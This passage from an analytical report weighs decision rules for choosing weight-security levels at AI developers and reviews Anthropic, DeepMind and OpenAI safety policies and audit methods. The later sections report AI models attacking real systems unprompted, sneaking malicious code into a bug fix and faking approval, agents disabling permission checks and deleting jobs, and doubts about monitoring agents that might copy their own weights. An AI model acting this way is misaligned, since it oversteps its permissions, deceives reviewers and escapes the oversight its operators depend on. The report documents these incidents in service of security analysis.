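According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), which reviews this research, counting harm to others raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. If a theft from the invented company would cost others $600 million, their expected loss at SL2 would be $162 million, and the company should spend at most about $60 million more on their behalf. This limit holds under the same conditions as the original one.

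### Best worst case

A company that doesn't trust any odds can look only at the worst outcome of each level and choose the level whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, if Cᵢ(x) is the cost of level x under threat i, it chooses the x with the smallest value of

maxᵢ Cᵢ(x)

The worst outcomes are $455 million at SL2, $420 million at SL3 and $380 million at SL4, so the invented company should now choose SL4.

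In all three cases, the worst outcome is an attack by a state that makes the company its top priority, so the other two rows don't affect the choice. The company would choose SL4 even if the chance of such an attack were one in a million, and would overpay by $55 million a year if only criminals were interested. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, a study of infrastructure planning, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe this as an extreme form of risk aversion and criticize the rule for letting a tiny improvement in one disaster scenario outweigh large improvements in most others.

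The choice also depends heavily on the least certain number in the example, the chance that a state's top-priority operation would steal the weights despite SL4. Nobody has good evidence on this. If the chance were 70% instead of 60%, the worst outcome at SL4 would be $430 million, and SL3 would have the best worst case.

Costs unrelated to security can change the answer too. Suppose a price war will cost the company $500 million if only criminals are interested, whatever level it chooses. The worst outcomes are then $555 million at SL2, $530 million at SL3 and $585 million at SL4, so a company choosing by worst outcome would switch to SL3, even though the price war is no reason to change its security.

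The rule makes more sense if an attacker will adapt to the company's actions. A state that wants the weights badly enough may raise its effort until it succeeds, which would make the worst case more likely than a list of separate scenarios suggests. But a state also has other targets and can give top priority to only a few operations.

### Smallest maximum regret

A fourth rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, avoids the problem with unrelated costs. It uses regret, the difference between the cost of a choice and the cost of the best choice for the threat that proved real:

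Rᵢ(x) = Cᵢ(x) − the lowest cost of any level under threat i

The company finds the largest regret for each level and chooses the level where it is smallest. The regrets in the example, in millions of dollars, are:

| Threat | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only criminals | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| A state's ordinary interest | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| A state's top priority | 75 | 40 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 100 | 40 | 55 |

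The company should choose SL3. The top-priority attack is still the most expensive scenario, but it no longer determines the choice by itself, because all three levels do badly against it. The price war would not affect the choice, since it adds the same amount to every level.

Several researchers have used this approach for defenders who know little about their attackers. In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) study an organisation that has to choose encryption methods without knowing the attacker's budget. They note that criminals and states differ vastly, and look for the choice that minimises the worst-case regret over the possible budgets. They assume the attacker sees which method protects the target before choosing how to attack it. Their defender can spread its messages over several methods, whereas a developer has to choose one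 level for each copy of a model.

*Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023) applies regret to a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. It notes that regret-based choices are often less conservative than worst-case ones, as in the invented example. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with every cost between 0 and 1. The regret rule had a lower average cost, about 0.329 compared with about 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

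The regret rule has an odd weakness, which is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a consultant adds an imaginary SL5 to the company's list. It would cost $300 million a year and leave a 1% chance of theft against criminals or an ordinary state operation, and a 10% chance against a top-priority one. Its cost against that last threat is $350 million, less than the $380 million of SL4, so the regret of every other level rises by $30 million in that row. The largest regrets are now:

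| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SL5 on the list | 100 | 40 | 55 | – |
| With SL5 on the list | 105 | 70 | 55 | 275 |

Under the regret rule, the company should now choose SL4, even though it doesn't want SL5 and adding SL5 made SL4 no better. Anderson and Zachary point out that interested parties can exploit this. A security chief who wants SL4 could get it by adding an extravagant alternative to the list, and a finance chief who wants SL3 could insist on removing it. The company should therefore include only levels that it could reach. Comparing options two at a time isn't reliable either, because the regret rule can then favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

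The choice of level can also depend on which threats the company includes. It might add a case in which a state has already recruited one of its employees, with a chance of theft of 60% at SL2, 40% at SL3 and 10% at SL4. SL3 would then cost $220 million and SL4 $130 million, so SL3's regret would be $90 million. SL4 would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the new threat is. Under the expected-cost rule, adding the threat with a 2% probability would only reduce SL3's advantage from $24.5 million to about $22 million.

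Anderson and Zachary show that this is a general problem. When a planner chooses a single amount from a continuous range, at most two of the listed scenarios affect the answer. They argue that a company that avoids arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Climate researchers face the same difficulty. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) uses the regret rule because nobody knows which climate model is right or how much weight to give to future generations. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that such work considered six prominent climate models without grounds for assuming that one of them was correct. It discusses adding a residual state to cover the other possibilities. A developer likewise has no grounds for assuming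 that its list of threats is complete. Few companies would have listed an AI agent looking for test answers before Hugging Face discovered one in its systems in July 2026.

### How the choice changes with the loss

The estimated loss from a theft matters as much as the rule. The table varies only that loss and keeps the same invented odds, prices and theft probabilities.

| Rule | Choose SL2 if a theft costs less than | Choose SL4 if a theft costs more than |
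|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | $127 million | $845 million |
| Smallest maximum regret | $107 million | $571 million |
| Best worst case | $150 million | $300 million |

The company should choose SL3 if the loss from a theft would fall between the two figures in each row. All three rules lead to SL3 if the loss would be $200 million, and to SL4 if it would be $1 billion. The choice of rule matters only if the estimated loss is between $107 million and $150 million or between $300 million and $845 million. Many disputes about the right attitude to risk may therefore actually be about how much harm a stolen model would do.

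The worst-case rule can be less cautious than the other two rules. For a theft that costs $140 million, it leads to SL2, while they lead to SL3. A top-priority state would probably steal the weights at either level, so the worst-case rule leads to the cheaper one and doesn't count how well SL3 works against criminals.

### What it would be worth to know the threat

If the company knew in advance which threat was real, it could choose the best level for it. It would pay $30 million if only criminals were interested, $105 million against ordinary state interest and $380 million against a top-priority operation. With odds of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is

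0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 105 + 0.1 × 380 = $87.5 million

Without this knowledge, the company's best choice is SL3, at $96 million. Perfect knowledge of the threat is therefore worth $8.5 million a year, and the company should never pay more than that for threat intelligence used only to choose a level.

To get this benefit, the company only has to learn whether any state is interested. SL4 is the best of the three levels against either kind of state interest, so finding out how highly the state ranks the company would not change the decision.

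Real intelligence is less reliable. A service might raise an alarm in 80% of the cases in which a state is interested, but also in 20% of the cases in which none is. If the company moves to SL4 after every alarm, correct alarms save it an average of $6.8 million a year and false alarms waste $6.6 million, so the service is worth only about $200,000 a year. If those rates were 90% and 10%, it would be worth about $4.4 million. Because SL4 is so expensive, a company considering such a service should ask how often the service raises false alarms as well as how many threats it finds.

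Information about the threat is worth most when two levels have similar expected costs. If a theft cost $800 million, SL3 would have an expected cost of $141.6 million and SL4 $144.8 million, and perfect knowledge of the threat would be worth $28 million a year. If a theft cost $150 million, SL3 would beat SL4 against all three threats, so learning more about the threat would not lead the company to choose SL4.

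The calculation assumes that the company can change its level as soon as it learns something about the threat, which is unrealistic for SL4. A warning a month before an attack would be worth much less than calculated. But threat information also has uses that the calculation leaves out, such as showing a company which software flaw attackers are exploiting that week.

Companies can also share information with each other, which Gordon and colleagues found makes them invest in security sooner, according to the review of research on security start-ups. A company that is unsure about a threat has a reason to postpone spending until it knows more, and shared information leaves it with less to gain from waiting.

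### When nobody can defend any odds

Some companies may feel that any figure for the chance of state interest would be a pure guess. Anderson and Zachary explain that planners in this position like the worst-case and regret rules because they give a clear procedure and nobody can accuse the planner of picking probabilities to favour one side.

However, such rules break some principles that most people would accept. Savage and later theorists showed that anyone who follows a set of reasonable-looking principles must act as if they had probabilities. A rule that doesn't amount to using probabilities will therefore violate at least one of these principles in some situation, as the regret rule does when it reacts to SL5. In defense of the regret rule, Anderson and Zachary cite a different set of eight principles, by Stoye, that only this rule satisfies.

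Anderson and Zachary set out a middle way in general form. The company gives a range for each probability, finds the least favourable odds within those ranges for each level, and chooses the level with the lowest expected cost under those odds. The invented company might feel able to defend a 50–80% chance that only criminals are interested and a 5–20% chance that it is a state's top priority. For all three levels, the least favourable odds are then 50% for criminals, 30% for ordinary state interest and 20% for top priority. The expected cost is $180 million at SL2, $135 million at SL3 and $150 million at SL4.

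With these ranges, the company should choose SL3, although the plain worst-case rule led to SL4. The plain rule is the same calculation with no limits on the odds, so it allows for a 100% chance of a top-priority attack, which almost any company can rule out. Refusing to give any odds is therefore a strong assumption, and probably a wrong one for a small developer that few governments have heard of.

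A company that can't narrow down the likelihood of state interest should at least work out how high it would have to be to justify SL4. In the example this threshold was about 72%, and a manager may be able to say whether the real likelihood is that high without having an estimate of their own. If the threshold were 15%, though, informed people could easily disagree about whether the company was above it.

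Outsiders have an interest in seeing the assumptions behind a company's choice of security level. RAND warned that one security team's peculiar view could have effects far beyond its own organisation. If a company publishes its scenarios and the threshold at which it would choose a different level, others can check its reasoning. It may have to withhold some details that would help attackers, but these rarely include the cost of a level or the assumed size of the loss.

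### When one mistake cannot be undone

The two possible errors look very different from inside the company. If it buys SL4 and only criminals are interested, it over-provisions and wastes $55 million a year. That money appears in the budget, and managers will ask about it every year. If it buys SL3 and a state takes an ordinary interest, it under-provisions, and its regret averages only $15 million a year. Each year it saves $60 million but runs an extra 15% risk of losing $500 million.

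The company can easily overlook that its security level is too low. At SL3, it has a four in five chance of getting through a year of ordinary state interest without a theft, and it may not notice a theft when one happens. A year with no detected theft is therefore weak evidence that the level was high enough.

The company can also reverse excess security spending, at least partly. Gordon and Loeb note that a company can dismiss security staff and sell equipment and software. But nobody can recall a stolen model. This difference does not by itself justify SL4, because the $500 million should already include all the damage the stolen copy will ever do.

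The difference matters more if the company expects to learn about its attackers. Say it has a new model worth $500 million every year and discovers the real threat after one year. If it has bought SL4 for nothing, it can return to SL3 at once, and the mistake costs $55 million. If it has stayed at SL3 and needs SL4, the change takes longer, and the regret of $15 million or $40 million builds up in each year of delay. The average regrets, weighted by the original odds, compare as follows:

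| Years until an SL3 company reaches SL4 | Starting at SL3 | Starting at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.5 million | $33 million |
| 3 | $25.5 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $34 million | $33 million |

With a delay of four years, SL4 becomes slightly cheaper on average than SL3, even though the threat and the loss are the same. With a delay of only two years, a company that starts at SL4 already has a lower maximum regret ($55 million) than one that starts at SL3 ($80 million).

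But some of the cost of SL4 can also be irreversible. If the company had spent $50 million on a special building that it couldn't sell, the cost of starting at SL4 by mistake would rise to $105 million and the average regret to $63 million. SL3 would then be the cheaper starting level even with a four-year delay. The company may also be unable to win back researchers who leave because of the restrictions, or regain the lead from a competitor who overtakes it while its own work slows down. A company that rents what it needs for SL4 risks less by starting there than one that has to build.

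All of these calculations are less reliable when a theft could cause a catastrophe. If one theft in a hundred led to a disaster that cost $50 billion, the average loss would rise by $500 million to $1 billion, enough for all the rules to lead to SL4. Gordon and Loeb excluded such cases because people facing a catastrophic loss would pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk. A company or government that takes the possibility seriously could reasonably pay more than $845 million for each theft it prevents.

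Almost any security budget looks justified if someone assumes a large enough disaster, even at a small probability. Estimates of the disaster's size and probability have to come from tests of what the model can do beyond what public models already allow. An estimated one in 100 chance of a $50 billion disaster would be hard to defend for a company whose model adds little to what anyone can download, but it could be too low for a developer whose unreleased model finds serious software flaws by itself.

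## How large developers set levels in their safety policies

Large developers' published policies use a simpler rule than any of these. The developer tests what a model can do, compares the results with a capability threshold set in advance, and applies the security the policy requires at that threshold.

### From a test result to a security level

The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping people with a basic science education to make biological weapons. It works out who might misuse that ability and how, and decides what protection a model with it would need.
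2. It tests its new models for the ability.
3. Once a model has the ability, or the developer can no longer make a good case that it doesn't, the developer applies the protection it chose in the first step.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the latest rewrite of its policy, the company calls such rules "if-then" commitments.

With a threshold policy, a company doesn't need a new estimate of attackers and losses for every model, as it would under the expected-cost rule. It considers attackers mainly when it writes the policy, and afterwards only test results change the level, so it doesn't have to guess whether a foreign intelligence service has taken an interest this year. A model's ability is also a reasonable substitute for some things the company can't observe. A model that can help design weapons would do more harm if stolen and would probably attract more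 capable thieves.

A model's abilities don't always match its risk of theft, though. A little-known company and a market leader with equally able models would have to meet the same security level, although spies are much more likely to target the leader. A model that earns billions but can't do anything dangerous triggers no threshold. The rule also leaves out the price of protection, so a developer can't use it to decide whether SL4 is worth the money.

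Thresholds don't change when comparable models become public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model crosses one threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new biological or chemical weapon without recruiting one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom the team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. If people could download an equally able model next year, Anthropic's model would still be above the threshold, although stealing it would add little to the danger.

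AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, also points out that a company may not have the matching security ready when it reaches a threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, with tests meant to give a warning while models were still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) away from the threshold.

The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. By RAND's estimates, this may be long enough to reach SL3, but it is far too short to put in place the measures against the most capable attackers. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) also says that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. In October 2024, the company replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates.

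The procedure depends on tests that can underestimate a model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques a thief would use, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely, but the policy has since required testers to match the effort they expect from attackers.

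Tests can also become too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Six months later, the company was even less confident. Its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Threshold policies let developers measure a model's capabilities instead of guessing about attackers, but for the most capable models those measurements increasingly depend on judgement.

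### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds were binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

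Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version keeps that division:

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software |
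| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily | Describe the models' behaviour and the monitoring in its risk reports | Internal restrictions, code review and monitoring, with no level for weight security |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research projects on much stronger security, and logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

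Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the last column, because catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. It adds that a developer that pauses while others continue may only let the least careful ones set the pace.

That column again requires an estimate of the attackers, because the exact level depends on the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by an enforceable safety regime. If two countries both joined such a regime, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A developer therefore can't tell from test results alone whether it needs SL4, since that also depends on who is outside the regime.

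Anthropic promises less protection against states in its new policy than in its old one. It had planned an ASL-4 standard, to be specified later, that would protect weights from state-level attackers. AI Lab Watch considered this promise hardly credible without a more detailed plan. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers the argument must cover.

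Anthropic also publishes two kinds of document that are supposed to show whether it is making progress. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026, the company reported that it had launched the planned projects on stronger security and set more detailed goals for them. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, describe the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

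*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, points out that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability. This is a large gap for weight security. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but limits Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking skills. The two models have identical weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader filters, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters.

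In July 2026, testers at AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs, a model attacked real targets without being told to. These attacks involved 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval for the change.

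Anthropic's policy has no threshold at which better hacking skills require stronger weight security. The company did respond to the danger from Mythos 5's abilities by restricting its release, but limiting customers' access doesn't protect the weight files.

Anthropic has also revised its thresholds, changing the one for AI research in April and July 2026 and the one for new weapons in May. Since July, a model that speeds up research doesn't cross the research threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. This clarification is sensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. It fits weight security less well, since a model that makes up for a slowdown elsewhere would help a thief just as much.

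In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient, but thinks companies should follow them even when that has some drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

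### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

AI Lab Watch compared the main developers' policies before Anthropic rewrote its own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest to RAND's scale. DeepMind sets several capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, and recommends a security level for each that is "generally aligned" with SL2, SL3 or SL4. It recommends about SL4 once humans are essentially no longer needed in AI research, and about SL3 for systems slightly below that point. But DeepMind repeatedly describes these levels as recommendations, and AI Lab Watch found no details of how the company would reach them.

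OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. The security standard for High lists general themes but doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. AI Lab Watch thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better, although the wording is too vague to be sure. OpenAI intended to define a security standard for Critical later.

The three developers also set different thresholds for AI research:

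| Developer | The threshold is reached when | Security attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Humans are essentially out of the loop in AI research | About SL4, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI (Critical) | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A standard that OpenAI had not yet defined |
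| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI probably doubles the rate of progress | About SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |

A doubling of progress would probably come well before a fivefold increase, so two companies with equally capable models could reach their thresholds at different times. Comparing only their security levels would not show this.

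OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is already relevant. According to AI Lab Watch, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. A company that defines a security standard only when a model is close to the threshold may have to design and build its protection at the same time.

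*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies, including Meta and xAI, and the median score was 18%. Many of the companies promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and it is unclear who has the final say on a pause. An outsider would struggle to predict from such a framework what security measures a test result would lead to.

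Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for these decisions. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If no one is assigned to compare test results with the thresholds, a model can cross one without anyone changing its security.

### Whom ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the best-documented case of a threshold leading to stronger protection. On 22 May 2025, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4, to reduce the risk that someone would use it for chemical or nuclear weapons (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The measures included limits on outgoing network traffic, which make theft of the weights more difficult and easier to detect. Anthropic's report on the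 change also listed two-person approval, control over the software on staff computers, and rules for changing code.

AI Lab Watch quotes the standard's aim, which was to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new combinations of attacks or a compromised insider
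- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop such attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

ASL-3 differs most from RAND's SL3 on insiders. Both are meant to stop criminal syndicates, but SL3 should also stop insiders, while ASL-3 covers only the less capable ones. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

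Anthropic added part of this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, and described the change as minor. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic made the change because it would soon have to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic may instead have checked its rules carefully for the first time because it was about to apply them.

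Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The weapons threshold behind ASL-3 is mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal the weights, so they hardly affected the total risk. Its other relevant threshold, for AI research, was about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

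A later mistake at Anthropic supports the first of these reasons. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 outside workers who rated the model's answers could use Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. They exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. Far more people got unfiltered access through this error than could ever have stolen the weights.

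But Anthropic could close that gap once it noticed it and check the transcripts afterwards, and it could do neither with stolen weights. The argument also assumes that a thief would keep the copy private. A single employee who published the files would give everyone an unguarded model, which is the situation the threshold is about. The number of possible thieves is therefore a poor guide to how many people would end up with the model.

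AI Lab Watch's main objection is that an attacker who takes over an insider's computer or account gains the insider's access. The exclusion covered people who could request access to systems that process the weights, probably including many employees. Many outside attackers can hack at least one of those employees. If ASL-3 doesn't protect the weights from the employees, it may not keep out the criminals it is supposed to stop.

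How serious this is depends on what an attacker can do with one account. Suppose 200 employees can request access, and criminals have a 0.5% chance per year of taking over any one of their accounts. The criminals have a 63% chance of controlling at least one account within a year. If one account is enough to copy the weights, the standard fails against criminals. If a second employee has to approve every request, and wrongly approves one false request in 20, the chance of theft falls to about 5%.

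The ASL-3 controls include approval by two people, so the objection doesn't show that the standard is worthless against hackers. A real employee could defeat this control more easily than a hacker, because colleagues know the employee, who can give a convincing reason for the request. The control could therefore stop most hijacked accounts without stopping a determined insider. But Anthropic would have to show that its controls work against a hijacked account with the highest level of access, and it has less reason to test this because the standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

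Another dispute concerns the companies that rent computers to Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, and the post expresses doubt that it could withstand spies at those providers. An Anthropic employee replied under the post that the May 2025 update had put this threat outside the policy. On that reading, the insider exclusion covers people at the firms that run Anthropic's servers as well as Anthropic's own staff.

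### What Anthropic's August 2026 report admits

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is, the appendix on weight security confirms that the protections are aimed at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer meets the standard needed to stop them.

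The company expects the problem to get harder for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have better security than others.
- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.
- Anthropic is making it harder to get a model without safeguards through legitimate accounts, for example by checking customers more strictly and blocking distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

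A threshold that depends only on ability would not register that thieves now have more reason to go after the weights.

The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. This may keep useful details from attackers, but readers can't tell whether the weak points are minor or affect the most important controls.

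The report also describes an incident relevant to insider risk. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover the employee or these agents, so the company noticed only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive computers.

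An agent that quietly copied files might not have attracted the same attention. Anthropic argues that it would notice a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company. The commentator thezvi finds this unconvincing, partly because Anthropic overlooked for some time that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. In three of those runs, the models hacked real websites. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated human insiders from the threats it covers because few employees could steal the weights. That reasoning is much weaker for AI agents, since a company can run thousands of them.

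Both rud.is and thezvi credit Anthropic for publishing such incidents even though doing so caused it some embarrassment. The Free Press Journal quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who is more critical. She thinks AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

### When rivals don't match the safeguards

Most of these policies allow a developer to do less if its competitors do less. AI Lab Watch quotes the clauses from the three main developers:

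| Developer | When it may lower its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Other organisations don't adopt similar measures | None in the clause |
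| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, which seriously endangers the world | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |

Anthropic no longer promises to meet the strictest safeguards even if its rivals don't, so it doesn't need a clause releasing it from that promise. Its current policy instead describes two competitive situations in which it must do more. If Anthropic has a model above its AI research threshold, or is about to, and clearly no rival will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of a catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying its work if necessary.

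Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. If its main justification for going ahead is the risk that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

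The argument for such clauses is strongest when a rival has an equally capable model and poor security. Suppose two companies have comparable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 36%. If the first company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls to 24%. But if the second company's risk is 90%, the same improvement lowers the chance only from 92% to 90.5%, so the first company would pay the full price of better security for almost no public benefit.

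The careful company could also fall behind. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that being at the frontier lets a company make safeguards practical enough for competitors to copy, and that governments take such a company's warnings about AI more seriously. The company would lose these benefits if strict security slowed it so much that it was no longer at the frontier.

The calculation depends on the assumptions that the models are equal and that one theft does as much harm as two. If the careful company has the better model, its security still matters a lot. A second theft can also matter, because it may give a model to a different state. A developer that wants to use such a clause should therefore have to show that its model offers a thief nothing that the rival's model doesn't.

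Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If every developer may lower its safeguards to match a careless rival's, the least careful company with a dangerous model sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, but they could still fall to slightly above that level. The DeepMind clause has no such requirement.

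Developers also can't observe each other's security. AI Lab Watch notes that even a company that wants to prove its security level has no good way to do so, and that each company will reasonably worry that its rivals are cutting corners. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, but weak protection of the weights is much harder to confirm than a missing filter, which anyone with an account can test for. A developer would probably have to rely on rumours, leaks or a publicly known theft.

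AI Lab Watch suggests that companies should at least say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they do less. Anthropic now does much of this. Its table of recommendations lists SL4 as the appropriate level for the most dangerous models, and the company acknowledges that its own protections don't stop sophisticated state attacks. AI Lab Watch thinks models that greatly speed up AI research will need SL5.

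## Laws, audits and tests of whether a level has been reached

A developer that chooses SL3 has reached it only if a criminal syndicate or an insider would probably fail to steal the weights, and nobody can observe that directly. A company that has never noticed a theft may have good security, good luck or poor monitoring. It needs tests to tell these apart, and outsiders need some way to learn the results.

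### How to test a level

The simplest test is to compare a company's defences with a control list, such as RAND's list for SL3. An auditor reads the rules, interviews staff and checks samples, for example to see whether a second person approved 50 recent changes to sensitive code. If staff had skipped approval for one change in 20, a random sample of 50 would include at least one unapproved change about 92% of the time.

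An auditor who works from a list can miss anything that isn't on it, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a partner's server. For state attackers, comparing a company's measures with the list is most useful for ruling a level out. A company without most of the SL4 measures has probably not reached SL4, but the experts behind the list disagreed about whether having all of them would be enough to stop a state from stealing the weights.

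In a penetration test, the company hires professionals to attack its systems within agreed limits. If they get in, the company has learned something certain, because a state could do the same. If they fail, it has learned much less. When n independent tests all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per test is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of tests, all failed | Chance of success that the company can't rule out |
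|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures apply only to attackers like the hired team. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks. In RAND's terms, an OC3 operation by ten professionals over four months takes about 170 person-weeks, and an OC4 operation by 100 people over a year takes 5,200. A large developer can afford a test on the scale of OC3 but can't buy a realistic OC4 test, partly because of the price and partly because hired testers aren't allowed to tap phone lines, threaten an employee's relatives or tamper with a supplier's products.

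The company can partly make up for this by giving testers the access a state might get from a zero-day, such as control of one server, and having them try to get past the remaining layers of defence. If they fail, the company knows that its security doesn't depend on one flawless piece of software. It still doesn't know how many layers a state could defeat at once, or whether a spy already works there as an administrator.

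An exfiltration test checks whether a thief could get the model weights out. The company makes a dummy file as large as the real weights, protects it in the same way, and hires a team to steal it. The company doesn't warn the staff who monitor alarms. Copying two terabytes at ten megabytes per second would take the team 2.3 days, so the company learns whether anyone notices in that time.

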